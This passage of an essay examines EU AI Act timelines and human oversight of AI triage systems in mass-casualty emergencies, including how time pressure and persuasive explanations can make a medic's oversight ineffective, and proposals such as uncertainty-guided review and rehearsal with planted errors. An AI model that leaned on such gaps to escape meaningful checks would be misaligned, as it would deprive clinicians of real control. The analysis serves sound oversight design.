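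These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the listed uses, including emergency triage, and the later one to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, which can include medical devices.

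The Act also does not apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not cover a battlefield system that copies a medic's priorities. The list classifies systems by their intended use, which for the blood van is delivery. The van therefore probably would not count as a patient triage system, even though it might have to decide whether a cyclist or a hospital patient gets help first. Other rules for vehicles would still apply.

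### Oversight with seconds to decide

A medic with a few seconds to accept or reject a recommendation may have the legal power to overrule it but not the time to check it. Suppose a system tags 100 casualties and makes five serious mistakes, and the medic can re-examine only 20 people. If the medic chooses them at random, they will include one of the five mistakes on average. If the medic instead re-examines the 20 people with the least certain tags, and four of the mistakes are among them, the medic can catch four. Oversight therefore depends heavily on whether the system's uncertainty estimates are accurate.

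A written explanation may not help much in the time available, and it may persuade the medic to accept a mistake. In another part of their study, Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten lay people rate three models' answers to patients' questions. The physicians found clear differences in quality, but the lay people rated all three models about equally well. A trained medic should judge an explanation better than a lay person would, though perhaps not while treating someone else. The medics who usually delegated to a system that shared their priorities might also be less inclined to check it.

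Ranisch and Salloch distinguish humans "in the loop", who take part in decisions, from humans "on the loop", who supervise and can step in. Article 14 requires oversight that suits the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting, and does not require a person to approve every triage tag. But a supervisor can step in only after noticing a problem, and a casualty wrongly tagged as able to wait may show no sign of the error until it is too late.

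Bisson and colleagues' proposal to call in a human before irreversible steps is difficult to apply in triage, because delay itself can be irreversible. If every dangerous delay triggered a review, the medic would spend the whole incident answering alerts. A narrower rule could let the system move patients up the queue on its own, but require a person to confirm any decision to classify someone as expectant and withhold treatment. If nobody could confirm it in time, the patient would stay in the immediate group. This would protect people from being abandoned by mistake, but it would sometimes send scarce help to a patient who cannot be saved.

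People can do much of the remaining oversight before the emergency, when they have time. Clinicians can decide which mistakes are worst, set the thresholds, and rehearse with a system whose output includes planted errors, to see how many they catch. If they catch hardly any, a button for overruling the system will not make their oversight effective.
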